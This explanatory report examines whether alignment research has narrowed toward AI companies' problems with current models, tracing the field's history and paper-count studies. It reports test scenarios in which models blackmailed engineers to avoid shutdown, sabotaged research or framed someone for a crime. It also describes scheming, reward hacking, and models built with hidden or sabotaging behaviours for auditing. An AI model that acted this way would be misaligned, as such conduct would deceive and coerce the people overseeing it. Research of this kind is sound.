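# Has alignment research narrowed toward the problems AI companies face with their current models?

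## What does it mean to say that alignment research has narrowed?

In December 2026 the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that its priorities had changed. For years the team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of understanding neural networks completely by breaking them down into parts a person can interpret. Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now put more effort into research likely to affect safety work "either immediately or in the medium term (6 to 18 months)".

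Some people who work on AI safety see changes like this across the whole field. They complain that alignment research has narrowed to the problems AI companies face with their current models, at the expense of theory and of research on dangers that only much more capable systems would pose.

### The terms

Alignment research is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when they cannot check its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment more broadly in its glossary, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". This definition does not specify whether the intentions are those of a developer, a user, a community or a whole society.

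A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, which in this report mainly means Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A lab first trains a neural network to learn patterns from a vast amount of text, which produces a raw language model. Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant. It includes further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones.

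Production alignment is work that makes a company's current or next model behave well in use. A typical question is which kind of training stops Claude from blackmailing people. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

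Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work meant to give reasons for confidence in a system before anyone builds or tests it. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, wants to do this work at scale. One of its example questions is which equilibria training can reach in debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge, who may know much less than they do, picks the winner. An equilibrium is a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. A proof that the debaters behave safely in equilibrium is of little use if practical training never gets them there. Resolution hopes to prove that, under stated assumptions about the training process, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data grow. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural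 networks, and Resolution does not expect to produce one for neural networks.

A long-range threat model is an account of how systems much more capable than today's could cause catastrophe. A well-known example is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that systems far beyond it will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such systems would therefore be lethal. One research question this raises is whether present training methods would give a superhuman system the goals its developers wanted, or other goals that happened to produce the same behaviour during training.

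"Long-range" problems here are those expected from more capable AI, however soon it arrives. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out that AI more capable than any human could arrive within a year or two. Concern about long-range problems can motivate experiments as well as theory.

### Three claims in one

Someone who says that alignment research has narrowed is usually making three claims: the mix of research has changed (composition), employment by AI companies caused the change (cause), and the change leaves important problems unsolved (harm).

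Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two. A researcher might think that the field moved towards experiments on language models because language models turned out to be the technology that worked, and that the move was correct. Another might think that the labs did pull people away from theory, but that theory was making no progress. People arguing about this usually switch between the claims without saying so, which is a problem because different evidence bears on each.

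In principle, one can measure changes in the field's composition by sorting papers, researchers or budgets into fixed categories and tracking their shares over several years. A falling share for theory, or for work on systems that people cannot supervise, would support the claim that alignment research has narrowed. Steady shares would count against it, as would growth outside the labs large enough to offset a decline inside them.

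Narrowing is hard to measure because people disagree about which research counts as work on aligning superintelligent AI. In *PSA*, a forum post of June 2026, two people who work on AI safety (though not, by their own account, on alignment) tried to list everyone working directly on that problem. They named the Alignment Research Center, a small theory nonprofit; probably Resolution; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independent researchers. That same month, a respondent who also counted research on honesty, supervision methods and the inner workings of models arrived at probably a few hundred people. Another respondent asked why DeepMind's work on debate made the list when other work on present-day methods did not, and it is hard to see a principled answer. The two writers later conceded that it was needlessly provocative to claim in their original title that almost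 nobody was doing this work, and that they had no strong view on where to draw the line.

Paper counts also miss unpublished work. One respondent said that people who make a lab's production models more honest learn a good deal about supervising AI and do not publish it. If that is common, paper counts understate how much production alignment the labs do.

### Shares and headcounts

Even a perfect count can support opposite conclusions. If a field grew from 100 researchers to 600, and the number doing theory grew from 40 to 60, theory's share would fall from 40% to 10% even though its headcount had risen by half.

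The new share is the old share multiplied by theory's growth and divided by the field's growth: 40% × 1.5 ÷ 6 = 10%. Any specialty that grows more slowly than its field loses share, even if it is doing well. To keep its 40%, theory would have needed to add 200 people instead of 20, for a total of 240.

In this example, then, alignment research has narrowed when measured by shares but not by totals. Which measure matters depends on the worry. If some theoretical problem needs 50 good people for a decade, a field with 60 theorists is better placed than one with 40, and the other 540 researchers don't by themselves hurt the theorists' work. Shares matter more where the groups compete for something scarce, such as computing power or newcomers who go where the jobs are. A bigger headcount is also little reassurance if powerful systems are now coming so much sooner that the larger group has less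 total working time.

Research can also narrow by taking fewer different approaches. Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". If the 540 all worked on the same three methods, the field would be narrow in a way that neither the 10% nor the 60 measures.

### Current models and current products

Not every experiment on an existing model is work for the company's product, though critics sometimes treat them all that way. Any count that made this mistake would be unreliable.

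Research on current models can address future dangers. One example is research on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for this kind of behaviour, ran experiments on existing models in environments that simulated future situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes harmful scheming as "a future risk category", and the company had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start doing it to a significant degree.

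Two Anthropic experiments make the difference clearer, because both had Claude do the research. In the later one, reported in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. In the earlier one, Claude looked for good ways to use a weak model to teach a stronger one. Better teachers are already available, so this is a proxy task for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Classifying research only by which models were used would put both experiments in the same category.

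A rough test is whether anyone would still want the result if the company withdrew the model. People would still want the result of the weak-teacher experiment, but they generally wouldn't want a new line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant.

A lot of work passes the test and also serves the product. Kutasov and colleagues were fixing Claude, and methods from their study went into later Claude models. They also found that training on close copies of the evaluation scenarios improved the evaluation score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who trained this way could lose sight of a problem without solving it. Anyone worried about far more capable systems would want to know that too. Anthropic's *Alignment* page assigns the team both keeping future models helpful, honest and harmless and designing the ideal persona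 for Claude, so a headcount can't show how much time the team spends on each.

### What would show that the labs caused it

The labs did not necessarily cause a change in the mix of research topics just because it happened while they were hiring. The case against them would be stronger if researchers dropped long-range questions soon after joining a lab while similar researchers elsewhere kept working on them. It would also be stronger if managers closed or redirected a team against its members' wishes. If university and nonprofit researchers made the same change at the same time, the technology would be the more likely cause, although this comparison is imperfect because some of them hope to work at a lab.

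Resolution's founders chose to stay independent partly because of what they call the "draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work" inside the labs (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They have relevant experience, since one of them, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at both OpenAI and DeepMind, but they were also raising money for an alternative to the labs. They expect to feel the same pull in their own organisation, which suggests that urgency causes some of the shift that critics attribute to employment at the labs. A respondent to *PSA* offered an explanation that doesn't involve employers: incremental work looks more attractive as AI improves, because current problems come to resemble the long-run problems that researchers were worried about.

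Hiring can also change a field's composition without changing what any researcher chooses to work on. In the invented field, if the 480 additional people outside theory would never have worked on alignment without a lab job, then the labs cut theory's share to a quarter of what it was without diverting anyone from theory.

### What would show that it does harm

Harm is the hardest of the three to establish, because the systems in question do not exist yet. Establishing it means showing that an unsolved problem matters, that current work is unlikely to solve it, and that more people working on the neglected approaches would make a difference.

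Good behaviour in today's models settles little either way, and people inside the labs admit this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what an average person would, though it would be close. But the same essay explains why Hubinger remains very worried about future models.

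Hubinger's colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful but makes the same distinction. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved over six months of 2025, and calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they cannot, many current methods will no longer work as they do now. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on one piece of that problem, supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. This counts against the idea that the labs ignore the hard problem, and against the assumption that more staff would have solved it.

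The disagreement over whether this narrowing is harmful is then largely about whether one plan will work. Leike thinks that people only have to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That system can then take on the rest, including aligning a superintelligence. If the plan works, having too few people on the long-range problem today does little harm, and better-behaved production models are a direct step towards the goal. If it fails, people will need the work that was neglected. Leike thinks people could catch a bad automated researcher, mainly because alignment research is their own field and they could read and understand what it was doing.

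## What did alignment researchers study before the labs had products to sell?

Anyone who says alignment research has narrowed is comparing it with an earlier period, most naturally the one from about 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed technical plan, to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In those years, some researchers wanted a mathematical theory of intelligent agents before anyone built a dangerous agent. Others started from the machine learning methods of the time and asked what would go wrong as they improved. Both groups worried mainly about systems that did not exist yet.

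### Theory first

MIRI worked on theory. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that good behaviour in tests is not enough reason to trust a system smarter than its testers, because the system may find strategies they never imagined. They argued that developers also need to know exactly what problem they want the system to solve and why they expect it to succeed.

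In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play chess by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model and wanted similar ideas for agents in general. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute adopted the name "agent foundations" in 2016 to distinguish this work from a second agenda.

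One of the problems concerns an AI system that can design a successor smarter than itself, and should do so only if the successor will be safe. The first system can't work out in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. So it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe.

The simplest version of the problem uses formal proof. The parent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it builds a successor that follows the same rule. The parent could conclude that its successor is safe if it could show that the successor does only what it has proved safe, that both use the same proof system, and that whatever this system proves is true.

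The problem is the claim that whatever the system proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can already prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove that 0 = 1. The parent can safely trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation of a self-improving system can prove less than the one before.

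Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practical AI systems don't decide what to do by formal proof. They thought toy systems that do were still worth studying, because many of the same obstacles had appeared in early attempts to replace proof with probability. They had only partial solutions.

None of this depended on any existing AI system, and Soares and Fallenstein assumed that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. They also chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to machines. For example, people should not rely on an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design one that has no such reasons. This worry applies directly to Jan Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher. Soares and Fallenstein did allow that early superhuman systems could take over much of the work if people could trust the results, and they wanted a theory that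 would justify that trust.

### Problems for machine learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Olah, wrote that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. They wanted problems that people could start experimenting on straight away.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it (side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not phones, without asking about every object (scalable oversight). It should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration). Cleaning methods it learned in an office might be dangerous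 in a factory (distributional shift).

These problems are harder than they sound. If the designers penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, it will also try to stop people from changing things. If they penalise it for being in a position to do damage, it may smash the vase now so that it can't break it later.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small test environments. Two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but failed to do what the designers wanted. This was expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling a difference between the two.

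Amodei and colleagues called MIRI's approach more philosophical than their own, which they expected to help with both short-term and long-term risks. But MIRI was also moving towards machine learning. Its second agenda (Taylor and colleagues, 2016) covered eight research areas, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. Taylor and colleagues insisted that a solution must also work on systems much more capable than those that existed then.

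### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued that alignment researchers should probably focus mostly on "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can match people in every area, and by "prosaic" Christiano meant built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

The argument depends on prosaic AGI being a real possibility. Christiano put the chance above 10%, which was enough for his argument and looks cautious now. He pointed out that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required understanding how to think.

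The argument also assumes that aligning a system takes extra work. In 2016 researchers could train a system to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit, but had no ready way to train one to pursue what people want. Christiano imagined automated companies run by very capable profit-maximisers. Shareholders would do well for as long as they and the law could control the systems, but that control might not last long. An agreement to hold such systems back would be risky, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage.

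Finally, Christiano argued that the work was worth starting before AGI existed. He thought having an AGI to study might make researchers several times more efficient but would not supply the missing ideas. If AGI came soon, it was more likely to be prosaic, and early work would matter most in that case. If AGI did require a new idea, it would probably still use many familiar techniques.

Some people at MIRI replied that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought nobody could be confident that it was infeasible, because that meant ruling out every possible solution. If alignment were infeasible, he thought the world would badly need to know, because preventing a catastrophe would then depend on coordination. MIRI began pursuing coordination seven years later, though nobody had shown that the problem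 was unsolvable.

Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment was about what today's methods might eventually produce, and it didn't depend on AI companies selling anything. Prosaic alignment is therefore different from production alignment, though the two are easy to confuse. A researcher who moved from agent foundations to machine learning could still be studying future dangers.

### Learning from human preferences

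It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly, and a robot trained on a rough formula tends to score well without doing what its owner wants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare examples of behaviour instead.

In this method, an agent acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score well with the reward model, and the process repeats with clips of the agent's new behaviour.

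The reward model scores a clip by adding up the reward it estimates for each moment. If two clips score A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions fit the person's choices as closely as possible.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The method worked less well on Atari games, where an agent trained on 5,500 comparisons never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. But when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to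 score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

The experiments used 2017 systems, but the aim was to let powerful future systems serve complex human values. Christiano did not expect the simple version to be enough. People find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system that behaved well until it had the chance to do serious harm could then act too quickly for anyone to correct it.

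Human feedback was the first of these research topics to become commercially useful. The same training method makes a language model a better assistant when people compare written answers instead of clips. The labs made this a standard part of post-training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

How much safety researchers contributed to the boom that followed is contentious. Christiano later defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A commenter there called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Someone else in the discussion thought the ChatGPT team would obviously have done this or something equally good anyway. If the first commenter is right, safety research helped create the commercial incentives that critics now blame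 for narrowing the field.

This history also makes paper counts hard to interpret. Research on human feedback in 2017 was an attempt to prepare for powerful AI, but a 2023 paper on much the same method could easily have been about improving a chatbot.

### Debate

Human feedback stops working when people can't tell which of two answers is better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all at OpenAI, introduced debate for such cases in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judges the debate. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to follow only this line of argument, not everything that could be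 said about Alaska and Bali.

To see how much debate might extend what a limited judge can decide, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they take to solve. They replaced the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single AI system gives it solutions to check, it can answer those in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters and polynomially many turns, it can answer those in PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

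For example, suppose Alice announces how many primes there are below about a million, and the judge only has time to test one number. Alice also has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests, so Alice can win only if her first count was right.

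Ordinary questions don't come with this guarantee. Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it, and they said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Language models were too weak to hold a useful debate in 2018, so the researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. When the judge could see only six pixels, having two agents compete over which ones to show raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is encouraging for the pixel task but is little evidence about debates that use arguments, because the agents couldn't show the judge false pixels.

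Debate was clearly meant for future systems, and researchers still study it. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long simulation, which no real system could do. At Google DeepMind, a year after ChatGPT came out, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially many (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considered how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and theorists were still studying the resources it requires in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Governments now fund some of this research. The Australian AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which received funding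 from an Australian government department.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021) and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory nonprofit. There, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to get an AI system to report something it knows and people can't see.

In their example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault with a diamond inside. It searches for actions after which, according to a prediction model, the camera will show the diamond in place. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the false picture correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering, so the obvious approach is to ask the model whether the diamond is still there.

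ARC imagined training an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer such questions. People would supply the right answers in simple cases that they fully understood, and hope that the reporter stayed honest in harder ones. But this training could produce either of two reporters. One translates what the model knows into human terms, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as people are right about the training cases, both reporters give the same answers and do equally well in training. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when honesty matters. If people make mistakes in the training cases, training even favours the second reporter.

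Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal. The researchers chose this standard because they wanted methods that would work even in the worst case.

The problem closely resembles one in MIRI's agenda, although agent foundations and prosaic alignment were rival programmes. Soares and Fallenstein had asked how a system that must produce diamonds could find "diamond" in its own model of the world if that model describes matter in unfamiliar terms. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledges the connection.

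The vault was hypothetical, and the worry was about much more capable systems. ARC hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it so difficult, but the problem remained unsolved. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, later started its own project on it. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem as still open, with no surefire way to recover knowledge that a system has and people don't.

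### Why MIRI moved away from research

MIRI's main effort from 2017 to 2020 was a new, mostly unpublished programme to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than neural networks. Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly for the time MIRI's leaders thought was left. They were no more hopeful about most of the alternatives other researchers had proposed.

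Agent foundations was a separate programme. Its team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Looking back in 2025, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, thought agent foundations had been a success in its day but that the later research push had produced essentially nothing.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the new hope was that governments would halt frontier AI development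 for long enough to find a realistic way forward. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, arguing that people should not attempt technical alignment at all until they had found ways to make themselves smarter.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, writing that research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run, and wanted more empirical researchers. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and argued that their failure was weak evidence that nobody could solve it.

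### How small the field was

The commenter's estimate is informal, but documents from the period also suggest that the group of researchers was very small. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, the human-preferences paper, the debate paper and the latent-knowledge report, and Dario Amodei co-wrote all but the last. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. More than 60% of the donations it reported for 2020 came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which had earlier expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research. The papers named here are the famous ones, and a full survey would turn up more people, especially in universities, but critics still can't point to a large and varied field that the labs then shrank.

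Early work on human-preference learning and debate came from researchers at AI companies, so a job at a lab did not prevent people from working on long-range problems in 2017 or 2018. This offers only limited reassurance about the present, because those researchers had no popular assistant to maintain.

The clearest move away from theory in these years was at MIRI, whose leaders cut back its research because they had lost confidence in their main programme. MIRI (2024) dates the start of the cutbacks to late 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The labs did not cause them by hiring MIRI's staff or redirecting its work, but they may have contributed indirectly, since their rapid progress was one reason MIRI thought time was running out.

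## What do counts of the labs' published safety papers show?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. Nearly two-thirds were about training models on human feedback or about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Only two were about designing AI to be safe from the start, and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

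These counts are weaker evidence of narrowing than they seem. The largest category includes both product work and preparation for superhuman systems, and a second team that sorted much of the same research differently made nearly the opposite complaint.

### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They looked for technical work on "safe AI development", meaning building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. This category is broader than alignment, since it includes keeping a chatbot from helping someone make a bioweapon. But it leaves out research on correcting systems after their release, and most work on problems such as stereotyping and leaks of personal data.

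The count covers January 2022 to July 2024, so it leaves out more recent papers. The researchers searched the three companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a large preprint server for titles containing certain safety-related terms. They included a paper if one of the labs had published it on its website or if the first author listed one of the labs as an affiliation. They then put each paper in the one category that fitted best, usually after reading only the title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices. Two of the eleven categories are empty because the researchers drew up the list beforehand, from existing research agendas and conversations with experts.

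| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output) | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
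| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger reasons to expect safety) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately given a dangerous trait so that people can study it) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The first version of this study left out relevant papers from the preprint server because of errors in the code. IAPS's summary of that version gives a total of 61 papers, with three empty categories instead of two. Delaney and colleagues apologised and finalised the corrected version on 25 September 2024. Both versions identified the same three neglected areas, but some categories contain only one or two papers, so a single missed paper could double a category's count.

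Four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, so the labs' published work was concentrated. It is harder to tell whether it was concentrated on their products, because "Enhancing human feedback" includes both the RLHF that companies use on their assistants and work on debate and experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one.

The 39% category even includes iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, developers train a more powerful system to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. A theorem about debate and a method for making a chatbot more polite would each count as one paper in this category.

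### Why a company would choose one topic over another

Because the labs don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research, to get some idea of what their count missed. The research might improve the company's reputation, which helps to attract staff and customers. It might also help the company comply with regulations or make its AI systems more useful. The researchers argued for these judgments but did not try to measure the benefits.

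Companies have their own reasons to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and don't need a safety team to persuade them. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to offend users, which protects the company's reputation. It also makes the chatbot less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. The biggest benefit is that the model becomes more useful, because it responds to what the user wants instead of just continuing the text.

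Debate is in the same category, but companies have less incentive to work on it because it isn't ready for use in products and so does little for their reputation or their current models. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected the labs to concentrate on the kinds of human-feedback research that bring benefits sooner. This is a smaller version of the complaint that alignment research has narrowed, but their own count can't test it because they didn't split the category.

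Safety by design does badly on all three. It covers attempts to replace deep learning, the technique behind today's models, with something that gives stronger reasons to expect safety. One approach would seek a mathematical proof that a system's risk stays below some threshold. The category also includes agent foundations and attempts to build AI that closely copies the human brain.

The public pays little attention to such long-term bets, and a regulator can't realistically order a company to make a theoretical breakthrough. The work is also unlikely to improve the next model, at least while companies can keep improving models by using more computing power. A demonstrably safe system might even be less capable at first.

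Some ways of suppressing the tendencies behind power-seeking would also make AI products worse. A company that sells an AI agent to manage a supply chain, for example, wants it to make complex plans and pursue its objectives persistently, and those same tendencies worry people about power-seeking AI.

Interpretability came second in the count, but the incentives explain the interest in it less well. Most customers would never notice progress in interpretability, and it would improve the product only indirectly, if at all. Better tools might help a company comply with rules that require AI systems to explain their decisions, but they might also bring those rules sooner.

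Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with corporate incentives in general, since Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers. (They give the total there as 17, although the category has 19.) But they left values out of their analysis, because they couldn't tell how a company's concern about AI risk would affect its choice of topics. This is a serious omission, because reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three labs, and the analysis can't show how much of that motive is left.

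Companies can also have a strong incentive to do research without having one to do it well. Regulators increasingly want companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, which gives the labs a reason to develop tests, but also a reason to develop ones that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues thought governments and philanthropists should consider funding this work regardless of how much of it the companies were doing.

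### What happened to the forecast

Delaney and colleagues used the incentives to make tentative predictions for the next few years. They expected the labs to keep working on the four big categories and to do somewhat more on honesty, power-seeking, unlearning and control. They thought model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without help from outside the companies.

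They were wrong about model organisms, at least at Anthropic, though their reasoning was sensible. Customers don't ask for models made deceptive on purpose, and publicity about them could alarm people. The research might also lead to new regulation, or help someone argue in court that the company knew about a danger in its products.

But Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists at least six pieces of research from March 2025 to March 2026 that used models with implanted faults or secrets. One, AuditBench, is a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, for testing whether auditors can find them.

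Such models can help a company test the pre-release checks it depends on, which it has good reason to do. In January 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that tested whether its checks would catch models trained to sabotage the company. Delaney and colleagues missed this practical benefit; they had thought such models would be of little use outside the specific danger under study.

Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception in their forecast, saying that Anthropic might continue with the method, which its researchers had pioneered, despite the usual incentives. The blog also covers only one lab, and some of its entries are short research notes, so six entries can't be compared directly with one paper.

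The prediction about multi-agent safety has held up better, although the original count of zero was misleading. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers had helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues explained that their search had missed such work for mundane reasons, such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title with none of the right keywords.

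They also expected the topic to become more relevant as companies built AI systems that act on their own. Anthropic's list, which runs to July 2026, has one clear example. In April 2026 its researchers reported that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

Nothing on the list looks like safety by design. This fits the forecast but only weakly supports it, because the blog belongs to a machine learning research team and would be an unlikely place to announce a replacement for machine learning.

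A much larger count suggests that all three topics are rare outside the labs too. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 safety papers. Three of these were mainly about model organisms, 19 were about multi-agent safety and 37 were about agent foundations. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) together made up 72% of the safety papers.

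This count covers everyone who published at the conferences, so concentration on a few popular topics doesn't seem unique to the labs. The count can also miss much of the work on a topic. It includes only three papers on model organisms in six years, which seems too few given how much work Anthropic alone has done on them. Some of that work was presumably never published at these conferences, and some could be classified under another topic, as AuditBench could be under auditing.

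### The opposite complaint

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also accuse AI companies of neglecting important problems, but they mean the harms that AI does in everyday use.

Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (the three frontier labs, Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. Credit for each paper was divided by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper.

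Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, and that most of the testing research dealt with models before release. Research on bias had become mainly a university subject. In the abstract on the publisher's page, they write that attention to harms in use has waned "as commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns have taken precedence". People who think alignment research has narrowed would not expect concern about human extinction to have taken precedence at the labs.

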